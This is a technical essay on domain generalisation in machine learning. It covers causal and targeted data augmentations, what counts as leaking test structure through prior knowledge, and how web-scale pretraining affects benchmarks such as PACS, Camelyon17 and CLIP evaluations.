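Ilse and colleagues give a causal account of why a well-matched augmentation works. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. The country where a photograph is taken affects both the landscape and which animal appears, so green pasture predicts cows. Let h_d be the features that come from the landscape, such as the colour of the ground, and h_y those that come from the animal, such as its shape. The image is x = f(h_d, h_y), and a network trained with ERM will probably use both kinds of feature.

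One could break the link between landscape and animal by taking a cow to the desert and photographing it there, which is an intervention in the causal sense. Ilse and colleagues show that an augmentation can replace this expedition if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where do(h_d) means setting the landscape features to random values. In other words, editing the finished picture must have the same effect as changing the landscape before taking it. Rotating a digit meets this condition almost exactly. Randomly changing the colours of a photograph does so only roughly, because it recolours the cow along with the grass.

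Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't check the condition in real applications. The augmentation might miss some landscape features or damage some animal features. They argue it can still improve generalisation if it removes more misleading than useful information.

Their procedure chooses an augmentation using only the training domains, and it picked rotation for Rotated MNIST. The ten candidates are changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, along with rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and horizontal and vertical flips. The procedure keeps the one that makes the domain hardest for a classifier to predict. In the causal model, an augmentation that hides the domain weakens the domain's effect on h_d.

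On natural data, this procedure has two weaknesses. The difference between the domains may not correspond to any of the ten operations. The procedure also favours whatever hides the domain best, even if that also removes information that would help predict the label in a new domain.

### Four kinds of feature

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, observe that some features that vary between domains are worth keeping. In iWildCam, the background depends on the camera, but it also shows whether the camera is in a savanna or a forest. Wild African elephants are very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Many of the animals are blurred, distant or half hidden, so a model may need the habitat to identify them.

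Gao and colleagues therefore classify features by whether they depend on the label and whether they depend on the domain. They define both kinds of dependence over the whole population of domains, because a feature can correlate with the label by chance in a few training domains. The table gives an example of each type from iWildCam.

| | Depends on the domain | Does not depend on the domain |
|---|---|---|
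| **Depends on the label** | Robust domain-dependent feature: habitat | Object feature: the animal's appearance |
| **Does not depend on the label** | Spurious domain-dependent feature: whether there are two trees or three | Noise: the direction in which the animal faces |

A generic augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, randomises only the noise. A domain-invariant augmentation is meant to randomise everything that depends on the domain, including the habitat in a camera-trap photograph. A targeted augmentation randomises the spurious domain-dependent features and keeps the robust ones. In the photograph, it would change the trees without turning savanna into forest.

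Ilse and colleagues' procedure belongs with the domain-invariant augmentations, since it searches for operations that hide the domain. Whether hiding the domain is a fault depends on the shifts the developer expects. If the model might be tested on an elephant in Guatemala, relying on habitat would be a mistake. Gao and colleagues want good average performance on new cameras that resemble the old ones, and they consider it unlikely that wild animals will appear on a different continent.

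### Why a few domains can mislead a model

Suppose there are only two training cameras, one in a savanna with two trees in view and one in a forest with three. The number of trees then predicts the habitat perfectly, so it also helps to predict the species. To remove this correlation, the developer would need more cameras, including some in savannas with three trees, because even a million more photographs from the same two cameras would preserve it.

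Gao and colleagues analyse this effect in a linear model. Each domain d has robust attributes μ_robust and spurious attributes μ_spu, drawn independently from normal distributions with variance τ². The features of each example scatter around the attributes of its domain with variance σ². The label is a number,

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise,

so the spurious attributes have no effect on it. The developer fits a linear regression to data from D training domains. Let p_dom be the number of dimensions of all the domain-dependent features together. If D is smaller than p_dom, there are some directions in which the training domains do not vary at all, and the regression cannot learn how attributes in those directions affect the label.

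The theorems concern the excess error, which is the expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. They assume unlimited examples from each training domain and γ² = τ²/σ² greater than one, so that examples from one domain resemble each other more than they resemble those from other domains. The error of a model that ignores all domain-dependent features serves as a yardstick:

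C = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²).

| Augmentation | Expected excess error on new domains |
|---|---|
| None or generic | At least C · (1 − D/p_dom) when D is below p_dom |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly C for any number of training domains |
| Targeted | Falls at least as fast as log(D)/D once D is large enough |

Generic augmentation doesn't help here because it makes up for a lack of examples, and the model already has unlimited examples. Domain-invariant augmentation removes the habitat along with the trees, so adding cameras can't reduce its error. With targeted augmentation, the regression only has to learn the effects of the robust attributes, which takes far fewer domains.

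In their simulations, Gao and colleagues use 5 robust and 500 spurious dimensions, with γ² = 10. For these values and 200 training domains, the bounds give an excess error of at least 0.60C without augmentation and at most about 0.06C with targeted augmentation. The simulations with 100,000 examples show the same pattern. With only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation also helps, because it stops the model from memorising individual examples by their noise. Domain-invariant augmentation also beats no augmentation at this sample size if there are few training domains.

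The theorem for targeted augmentation doesn't cover all the real datasets that Gao and colleagues study. Even with a single robust dimension, it requires at least 29 training domains. Camelyon17 has three, each a hospital, and their dataset of bird calls has nine, each a microphone. The linear model explains why targeted augmentation might work on these datasets, but doesn't guarantee success.

### Designing the three augmentations

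For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animal and paste it onto an empty photograph from another camera. Software has already outlined the animals, and 48,021 of the 129,809 training photographs contain no animal. They paste a zebra, for example, only onto backgrounds from training cameras that have also photographed zebras. This changes the trees and rocks but roughly preserves the habitat, without anyone having to label habitats.

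The augmentation for Camelyon17 came from pathology, where Tellez and colleagues had published it in 2018. Laboratories commonly colour tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and the resulting shades differ between hospitals. Stain colour jitter first estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains. If x is the image and M a fixed matrix that describes the colours of the dyes, the estimate is

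S = −log(x) · M⁻¹,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The method then multiplies S by a random number close to one, adds a random number close to zero, and converts the result back into an image. Gao and colleagues tried maximum changes of 0.05 and 0.1 for both numbers. The cells keep their shapes, which matter for recognising a tumour.

Within the Camelyon17 training hospitals, tumour and healthy patches differ in average colour, so a network can do fairly well in training by applying a colour threshold. That threshold may be wrong for a hospital with different staining. Some other differences between hospitals are worth keeping, such as cancer stage, which affects what the tumour tissue looks like. Most patients in two of the training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those in the third had a later stage.

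Stain jitter succeeded even though the DeepMind team found that ordinary colour changes hurt on Camelyon17. A likely explanation is that ordinary colour changes treat a slide like any other photograph and can produce colours that neither dye would give, whereas stain jitter varies the amounts of the dyes. But the experiments also used different networks and settings, so the comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation. If this explanation is right, choosing a good augmentation requires knowing how the colour differences between hospitals arise, not just that they exist.

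Gao and colleagues assembled the third dataset, BirdCalls, themselves. It contains 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in the northeastern United States, Hawaii and the southwestern Amazon Basin. Each clip is converted to a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, which the model classifies as one of 31 species or as containing no bird. The augmentation pastes a call onto a birdless recording from the same region, which changes the microphone noise but keeps regional sounds such as insects. It also varies the picture's colours to imitate different volume settings.

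### What the knowledge was worth

The table compares these augmentations with other methods on new domains. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of the species' appearances that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones. LISA blends examples of the same class from different domains. DeepCORAL and IRM, like DANN, encourage invariance between domains during training.

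| Training | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | BirdCalls (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3% | 75.3% | 31.8% |
| LISA | 29.6% | 73.6% | 29.4% |
| DANN or a variant | 28.6% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepCORAL | 30.3% | 62.3% | 27.7% |
| IRM | 27.8% | 62.4% | 28.3% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5% | 90.5% | 37.8% |

Targeted augmentation beat the best competitor by 3.2 points on iWildCam, 15.2 on Camelyon17 and 6.0 on BirdCalls. Invariance methods, which try to learn from the training domains what to ignore, mostly did no better than ordinary training. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation also had positive effective robustness, meaning that its models scored above the line Miller and colleagues had fitted between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. Generic augmentations only moved models along that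 line.

Gao and colleagues tested whether preserving the habitat matters by repeating the experiments without the restriction. When they pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, macro F1 on iWildCam fell from 36.5% to 34.7%. When they pasted bird calls onto recordings from any region, macro F1 fell from 37.8% to 33.7%. Pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, as inferred from rough coordinates, gave 36.7%, close to the 36.5% from the rule about shared species, which suggests that the rule does preserve the habitat.

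However, the restriction accounts for less than half of the total gain. On iWildCam, unrestricted pasting raised macro F1 by 4.5 points over no augmentation, and the restriction added another 1.8. On BirdCalls, the gains were 5.9 and 4.1 points. Unrestricted pasting randomises the habitat, so it is closer to a domain-invariant augmentation, yet it beat every generic method on both datasets. The linear model with unlimited data predicts that it would do worse than no augmentation. Real datasets are probably more like the simulations with few examples, in which randomising too much is still better than randomising nothing.

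The BirdCalls result needs some caution, because the same researchers built the test and designed the augmentation for it, and the test set has only 724 clips from three microphones. There is also plenty of room for improvement. In a separate check on part of the test set, a model trained on just 365 clips from the test microphones reached a macro F1 of 51.9%, against 23.9% for a model trained on the ordinary training set.

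Specialised knowledge added much less to a strong pretrained model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, on two of the datasets. On Camelyon17, it scored 96.0% without stain jitter and 97.1% with it, a gain of 1.1 points compared with 25.3 for the smaller network. Even without the jitter, CLIP did better on images from the new hospital than the smaller network did with it. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation raised CLIP's macro F1 from 43.5% to 45.5%.

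### Using unlabelled images in place of expertise

Targeted augmentation takes work for every new dataset. It can require knowledge of tissue stains, for example, or an outline of each animal to be pasted. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Frequency-Pixel Connect, which uses the same procedure for every dataset.

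The method applies a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases preserve much of the layout of the image, while the amplitudes carry more of its overall style. To alter an image x₁ with the help of an image x₂ from another domain, the method mixes part of their amplitudes,

A_mix = (1 − λ) · A(x₁) + λ · A(x₂),

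and combines the result with the phases of x₁. This can produce artefacts and lose detail. The method therefore also blends the pixels of the two images directly, and takes a weighted average of the two results.

Wang and colleagues report that their method improves on generic methods by 3.0 points in F1 on iWildCam, 4.9 points in accuracy on Camelyon17 and 6.4 points in F1 on BirdCalls. The improvement is 9.1 points in accuracy for classifying galaxies photographed by a different telescope. They say their method also beats augmentations designed for the individual datasets.

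However, x₂ can be an unlabelled image from the test domain, and the network also sees such images during pretraining. This makes the method a form of domain adaptation. A developer no longer has to know that hospitals stain tissue differently, because the new hospital's own slides supply the colours. The results therefore don't show that a general procedure can replace expertise when no data from the new hospital are available, since the developer could then mix in images only from the other training domains.

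It is also unclear whether the method is targeted in Gao and colleagues' sense. Mixing a savanna photograph with one from a forest could blur the difference between the habitats. Wang and colleagues say in one place that amplitude mixing preserves robust domain-dependent features and in another that their method varies them.

### Is stain jitter like rotating the digits?

One well-chosen augmentation adds 15 points on Camelyon17, which resembles what happened when Ilse and colleagues rotated the digits in Rotated MNIST. Before the benchmark existed, pathologists knew that staining varied between hospitals, and Tellez and colleagues published the augmentation two years before WILDS appeared. A developer who randomly varies the stain colours in training therefore prepares the model for what is probably the largest difference between the training and test data.

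But stain jitter doesn't reproduce the test data as rotation does. It produces shades close to those of the training hospitals, without information about the test hospital's shade, and leaves differences between patients unchanged. With rotated digits, the share of augmented data that matches the test data is known and limits the test error, but nobody can calculate such a share for Camelyon17.

The scores are consistent with this distinction. With random rotations, accuracy on Rotated MNIST was almost the same whichever angle was missing from the training data. With stain jitter, the network scored 96.7% on new patches from the training hospitals and 90.5% on the test hospital, a gap of 6.2 points. The gap was 24.1 points without augmentation, so the jitter closed about three-quarters of it. The remaining gap suggests that the test hospital still differs in ways the jitter did not cover.

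A developer in a real hospital could use the same knowledge, since the next hospital's stains will differ too, so the result on Camelyon17 is more informative than a high score from rotating digits. The result is much weaker evidence about new hospitals in general, because the benchmark tests on only one. Gao and colleagues trained each network 20 times, which reduces the effect of chance in training but doesn't test how the networks would perform at a hospital with a different scanner or different patients. If the next hospital used familiar stains but produced blurrier images, stain jitter might not help.

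iWildCam provides better evidence on this point, even though the improvement there is smaller. Its validation and test sets together contain 80 cameras, so the result depends less on the peculiarities of any one location. The split between training and test cameras is random, however, so most test cameras probably stand in habitats that the training cameras also cover. An ecologist who set up cameras in a country without any training data could not count on the same benefit from preserving the habitat.

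## When does prior knowledge count as leaking the test?

Stain jitter on Camelyon17 and rotation on Rotated MNIST both work because a developer knew something about the test before training. Nobody could follow a rule against all prior knowledge, because doing better than chance requires assuming that something in the training data carries over to the test. Suppose that none of the test images appear in training, that each has one of two labels, and that every way of assigning the labels is equally likely. Any classifier then gets half of them right on average, however well it did in training.

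Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that ERM also depends on an assumption, namely that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Each domain generalisation algorithm relies on some other kind of invariance, and they call all of these assumptions untestable. On Colored MNIST, for example, ERM relies on colour, while IRM should discard it because colour agrees with the label at different rates in the two training domains (80% and 90%). Relying on colour would have helped if the rate in the third domain had been 85%, and nothing in the training data rules that out.

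Some prior knowledge is therefore legitimate, but it is hard to say which. Test structure leaks when a developer uses knowledge of how the test data differ from the training data, without using any test examples, and the score no longer measures what people claim it does. There are at least five ways to decide whether this has happened.

### The origin of the shift

The 2020 version of DomainBed permits prior knowledge about natural shifts but not synthetic ones. This makes sense in typical cases. A developer can reproduce a synthetic shift exactly from its code, whereas knowledge about hospitals is always incomplete, and much of it will also hold at a new hospital. The rule is also easy to apply, because a designer can decide once for each dataset whether to allow prior knowledge.

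On natural benchmarks, however, the rule allows too much. Suppose a developer learns that one hospital's slides are unusually purple and tints every training slide to match. The rule permits this because the shift is natural, but if that hospital supplies the test data, the score will reveal little about how the model would perform at any other hospital. The rule also forbids too much when users face the synthetic shift in practice, as they can with JPEG compression.

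### Exact copies and close imitations

A narrower rule, as on ImageNet-C, bans only the transformations that produced the test data. Anyone can check compliance by comparing the training code with the code that generated the test data. Developers of language models follow a similar standard when they search training data for test questions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), on choosing a mixture of training tasks, describes such a search through 6,072,160 examples from 309 tasks. It distinguishes leaked questions from related skills. Two training datasets exercise multi-step reasoning, which one test benchmark also requires, but this doesn't mean the model saw the benchmark's questions.

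A developer can obey this rule and still defeat its purpose. If a benchmark rotates its test digits by exactly 45 degrees, the developer can still train on digits rotated by 44 and 46 degrees. Mintun and colleagues made the same point with the overlaid, shifted image copies that resemble motion blur.

A ban on lookalikes would cover both examples and has some precedent. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, the developers of the Flan language models removed 44 tasks related to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from their training data.

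Resemblance between training and test images comes in degrees, and nobody has a principled threshold for how much is too much. Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance measures resemblance but doesn't supply that threshold. A strict ban on resemblance would also make learning impossible, because a developer who had to avoid every image that resembled the test in any way would have nothing left to train on. Mintun and colleagues welcome the fact that networks generalise between similar transformations.

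### What the developer knew

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. A system shows system-centric generalisation if it handles situations it has not encountered before, and developer-aware generalisation if those situations are also new to its developer.

Rotated MNIST illustrates the difference between system-centric and developer-aware generalisation. A network trained on digits rotated to the held-out angle shows neither. If the developer builds rotation invariance into the network instead of augmenting the data, the network shows system-centric generalisation, because it has never encountered that angle. But it doesn't show developer-aware generalisation, because the developer anticipated the angle and designed for it. The developer-aware criterion therefore treats augmentation and architecture alike.

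Chollet's wider argument is that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights, his measure is an average over tasks of

GD / (P + E),

where GD is the generalisation difficulty of the task, P the relevant prior knowledge in the system at the start, and E the relevant experience it gains in training. The system-centric version of the difficulty is

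GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

Sol is the shortest program that solves the test to a required standard, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Sol, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Sol when given TrainSol. In the developer-aware version, this second program also receives the system's initial state, so whatever the developer built in no longer adds to the difficulty.

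Suppose, for illustration, that the solution to a rotated-digit task is 100 bits long and training supplies 60 of them. A system that starts with no relevant knowledge has GD = 0.4, P = 0 and E = 0.6, so its score, GD / (P + E), is 0.67. If the developer builds in 20 of the missing 40 bits, GD falls to 0.2, P rises to 0.2, and the score drops to 0.25. If the developer builds in all 40, the score is zero, even though the classifier may now read every digit correctly.

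Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real network. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) notes that H is uncomputable and that no computable function even approximates it to within a fixed error. The ratio also depends on the programming language. If H(Sol | TrainSol) is 1 and H(Sol) is 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the difficulty is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich still thinks the formalism can serve as inspiration.

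Other objections concern the definition of intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, asks what real-world phenomenon the model captures. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on this definition may measure skill at one class of puzzle. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and prefers one based on prediction to one based on learning efficiency. Asking whether a test situation was new to the developer can be useful even if all these objections are right.

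A more practical problem is that outsiders can't observe what a developer had in mind. Hendrycks helped to create both ImageNet-C and AugMix, so he already knew about motion blur when he worked on AugMix. He and his colleagues left blur out of the training operations, but nobody else can tell whether their knowledge of the test influenced which operations they kept. Once a benchmark is public, every later developer can know the test situations, so on a strict reading no score on it can show developer-aware generalisation.

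Hidden tests help with this. Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC's official scores come from private puzzles. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that secrecy is not enough if the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones, because a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the solutions. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not.

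ARC allows some prior knowledge. ARC Prize argues that when a system has extensive task-specific knowledge, its score measures how cleverly the developer encoded it. ARC's designers therefore limit the puzzles to a short list of basic concepts that people share. The list includes rotation, which DomainBed's designers specifically ruled out on Rotated MNIST. Both choices are reasonable, because ARC, unlike Rotated MNIST, isn't meant to test whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar angle.

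### What the score is supposed to show

This difference between ARC and Rotated MNIST suggests that whether prior knowledge counts as a leak depends on the claim the score is meant to support. For instance, if a network is trained on rotated images, a high score on Rotated MNIST is still evidence that it can read tilted digits, but not that it can cope with unseen angles.

In a similar case, *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the instruction data of two fine-tuned language models for examples of the tasks used to test them. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the search found 33 examples in Vicuna's data and none in Alpaca's. Vicuna improved on the original LLaMA by 10.6% and Alpaca by 3.1%. Two models are too few to show how much the examples helped, but their presence in Vicuna's data undermines any claim that Vicuna does the task with few or no examples,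 though not the claim that it can do the task.

The main objection to this criterion is that claims are easy to change. If an augmentation turns out to imitate the test, the researcher can say afterwards that the paper only claimed robustness to those 15 corruptions. Leaderboards often rank scores without stating any claim. The criterion therefore works only if researchers say beforehand which situations the score should represent, such as new hospitals that use the same two dyes, and disclose what prior knowledge they built into the method.

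### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to five uses of prior knowledge. The last column gives a claim that each use would undermine.

| Prior knowledge | Origin | Exact copy | Similarity | Developer's knowledge | Claim it would undermine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations on Rotated MNIST | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak | The network can read digits at unseen angles |
| Greyscale on Colored MNIST | Leak | Fair | Unclear | Leak | The method learns to ignore colour |
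| Shifted overlays on ImageNet-C | Unclear | Fair | Leak | Unclear | The network withstands unfamiliar corruptions |
| Stain jitter on Camelyon17 | Fair | Fair | Leak | Leak | The method learns from three hospitals what to ignore |
| Horizontal flips on photographs | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | None of the usual ones |

A developer who converts images to greyscale can leak the structure of a test without breaking either rule about copying it. The designers of Colored MNIST made the shift by colouring digits, so removing the colour doesn't use the test transformation. Grey digits don't look especially like red or green ones either. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, and greyscale removes the one feature whose relation to the label changes.

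It is unclear how the origin rule applies to shifted overlays, because DomainBed's wording leaves open how much prior knowledge is too much. Judging by what the developer knew is no easier, since a sideways shift is an ordinary augmentation that someone might choose with or without motion blur in mind.

The disagreement over stain jitter reflects two different uses of Camelyon17. A hospital that wants a reliable tumour detector should welcome the jitter. But when a researcher is comparing algorithms that are supposed to discover what varies between hospitals, the jitter gives the algorithms a large part of the answer.

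Flipping training images is fair on ordinary photographs because a mirrored car is still a car, and the test images don't differ from the training images in which way objects face. If a designer built the test set by mirroring photographs, training on flips would leak the test under every criterion, at least if the claim were that the network copes with mirror images it never trained on. Developers shouldn't flip pictures of letters, because a mirrored "b" is a "d" and would have the wrong label.

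### When the synthetic shift is the real problem

Mintun and colleagues note that compression effects are common in real data. Suppose a company classifies photographs that users upload, many of them heavily compressed. Its developers should train on compressed copies, and a test on other compressed photographs then measures what the company needs to know. But JPEG compression is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so both the origin rule and the ban on exact copies would forbid training on compressed copies for that benchmark. The origin rule also treats JPEG damage as synthetic if a researcher adds it to existing photographs, but natural if it was already there when users uploaded them.

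The company's result would mislead only if someone presented it as evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. To avoid this, the developers could report accuracy on compressed photographs separately from the average over the other corruptions.

Orientation in microscopy is similar. A slice of tissue has no natural top or bottom, so a slide can reach the microscope at any angle. Rotated patches are therefore as realistic as the originals, and the knowledge that orientation doesn't matter holds for every slide at every hospital. This would be true even if a designer rotated the test patches by computer and a developer applied exactly the same transformation to the training patches. With digits, orientation can matter, since it helps to tell a 6 from a 9, and the benchmark holds out an angle to see how a network handles one it hasn't trained on.

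In both examples, the knowledge will still be true when someone uses the model outside the benchmark, whereas the purple tint of one hospital is useful only for one test set. Whether the knowledge holds outside the benchmark seems a better guide to leakage than whether the shift is synthetic, although the answer ultimately depends on what is being claimed. Even in microscopy, rotating the training patches would undermine a claim that the network discovered from the data that orientation is irrelevant.

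### Giving the baseline the same knowledge

Researchers who disagree about what counts as leaking the test can still compare methods fairly. They can give ERM the same prior knowledge as the new method and check whether the new method still does better.

Suppose a paper combines a new training method for tumour detection with stain jitter and reports 88% accuracy at a new hospital, compared with 70% for plain ERM (these numbers are invented). To check where the 18 points come from, someone runs the new method without stain jitter and ERM with it.

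| Training | Without stain jitter | With stain jitter |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70% | 86% |
| New method | 74% | 88% |

The reported advantage splits into two parts:

88 − 70 = (86 − 70) + (88 − 86).

Giving ERM the jitter accounts for 16 of the 18 points. The new method adds only two, which may be noise. If accuracy has a standard deviation of three points between training runs, and each figure is an average of five runs, the difference between two figures has a standard error of √2 × 3 / √5, or about 1.9 points. If ERM with jitter had reached only 80%, the new method would have led by eight points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

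If the new method is meant to replace the knowledge, it should instead be tested without jitter against ERM with jitter. Reaching 86% would match ERM with jitter without using any knowledge of stains, which would be impressive even if the method's advantage disappeared once ERM received the jitter as well. In the invented table, the new method reaches only 74% without jitter, so it recovers four of the 16 points that jitter adds to ERM.

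The check makes the comparison fair, but it can't make an uninformative test informative, for example when both methods train on rotated digits.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the same principle in DomainBed, where they gave ERM and eight domain generalisation algorithms the same networks, augmentations and number of tuning trials. No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. Their ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for a specialised method from 2019. They credit the larger network, augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that competing methods might also improve with these changes.

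Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, ran a comparable check on language models. Developers often report that fine-tuning on reasoning problems greatly raises a model's score on mathematics tests, but this fine-tuning includes questions similar to the test's, which the original model has not been trained on. Wang and Heckel therefore gave all the models the same extra training. They used reinforcement learning, first on one question with its answer, and then on the benchmark's questions without answers, using each model's own most common answer to a question as the target.

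In the published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models had trained on the test questions, the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead. But in a separate check, the models did almost equally well on questions held back from training.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This is plausible, but practice on mathematics questions may also have taught the original model some of the reasoning the others had learned from fine-tuning. In that case, the check would have removed a real difference in reasoning along with the unfair difference in familiarity.

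How a baseline receives the knowledge also matters. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a smaller model on 1,000 worked examples, its accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the examples came from. Similarly, a researcher who adds stain jitter to ERM should tune the jitter's strength as carefully for ERM as for the new method.

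## Can a test still be unseen for a model trained on web data?

Pretraining on web data can prepare a model for a test much as training on rotated digits or varied stain colours does, even if no developer chose an augmentation. Web image collections contain shaky photographs, heavily compressed pictures, pencil sketches and scanned paintings. A model trained on such a collection may have learned from thousands of examples of a shift that is supposed to be new at test time, and banning augmentations does not prevent this.

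### Photographs in the pretrained weights

Domain generalisation research had a milder form of this problem before web-scale training. PACS came with a baseline network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and later work kept the practice so that scores stayed comparable. When the benchmark holds out the photographs in PACS, the network has already trained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, although the benchmark's own training images of dogs and horses are all paintings, cartoons and sketches.

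Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested how much this matters by training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in two ways. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so the features come entirely from ImageNet. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, so it makes more use of the training domains. They also measured how far each test domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images:

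FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors, Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices, and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

| Held-out domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |
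| OfficeHome, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |

On PACS photographs and most of OfficeHome (pictures of everyday objects in four styles), the network did at least as well when it learned almost nothing from the training domains as when it was fine-tuned on them. On PACS sketches, which look least like ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 31 points higher. Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy on photograph-like domains comes from the pretrained weights. An algorithm could then rank higher by better preserving those weights, without generalising any better from the training domains.

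The evidence is good but indirect. Theoretical work that Yu and colleagues cite predicts that fine-tuning can also damage useful general features, and linear probing would then win even if the test didn't especially resemble ImageNet. A resemblance in style also isn't enough to produce the effect. Terra Incognita, a camera-trap dataset, consists entirely of photographs, yet fine-tuning beat linear probing there by 48.1% to 37.6%.

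Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or, where the dataset is too small for that, starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned from images without category labels. With MoCo-v2, one such method, linear-probing accuracy on OfficeHome fell from 67.9% to 43.4%, and fine-tuning was ahead again at 57.3%. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less leakage. But self-supervised pretraining removes only the labels, and the network has still seen many photographs. Fine-tuned accuracy also fell by eight points, so weaker features may explain part of the change.

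### Different weights, different rankings

Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several domains to limit oracle selection (tuning on test data), because a single set of hyperparameters is harder to fit to all of them. DomainBed's software can select hyperparameters without test data, but a developer can still use earlier test results to narrow the range that the software searches.

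They checked this on NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by context, such as grass or dim light. They trained on three contexts and tested on three others. When they chose hyperparameters separately for each test domain, oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points over selection on held-out training data. When they used the same hyperparameters for all three test domains, the gain fell to 0.72 points. With the training and test contexts swapped, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. These gains are small, but many algorithms also differ by only small amounts.

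Yu and colleagues then reran ten algorithms with self-supervised weights, using two test domains per model where the dataset had enough domains. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets for six of the algorithms, with each one's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Algorithm | Supervised ResNet-50 | Self-supervised ResNet-50 | Self-supervised vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
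| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2% (4) | 65.2% (9) | 71.2% (9) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |

Fishr and SagNet, which are designed for invariance between domains, lost their lead over ERM. RSC rose to second place, and SWAD, which favours solutions where small weight changes hardly affect the error, stayed first throughout. RSC's gain on the ResNet-50 is substantial, from 0.6 points behind ERM to 2.2 ahead. On the vision transformer, only 0.2 points separate second place from sixth, so the ranks there mean very little.

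The new rankings also agree better with those from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation is 0.58 for the self-supervised ResNet-50 and 0.60 for the transformer, compared with 0.26 for supervised weights. These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only ten algorithms. The new protocol changed at once the pretraining, the number of test domains and the amount of tuning, so leakage may not explain every change in rank.

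### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP is trained on captioned images from the web and can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. Its robustness surprised researchers. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose only about 6. CLIP also does far better than those models on sketches and paintings.

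Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the source of the images, captions in training, text descriptions at test time, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. The text didn't make the network more robust. Of the five, only a more diverse collection of images produced large gains in effective robustness.

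However, this doesn't settle why the images help. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on sketches, or the collection might contain a lot of sketches.

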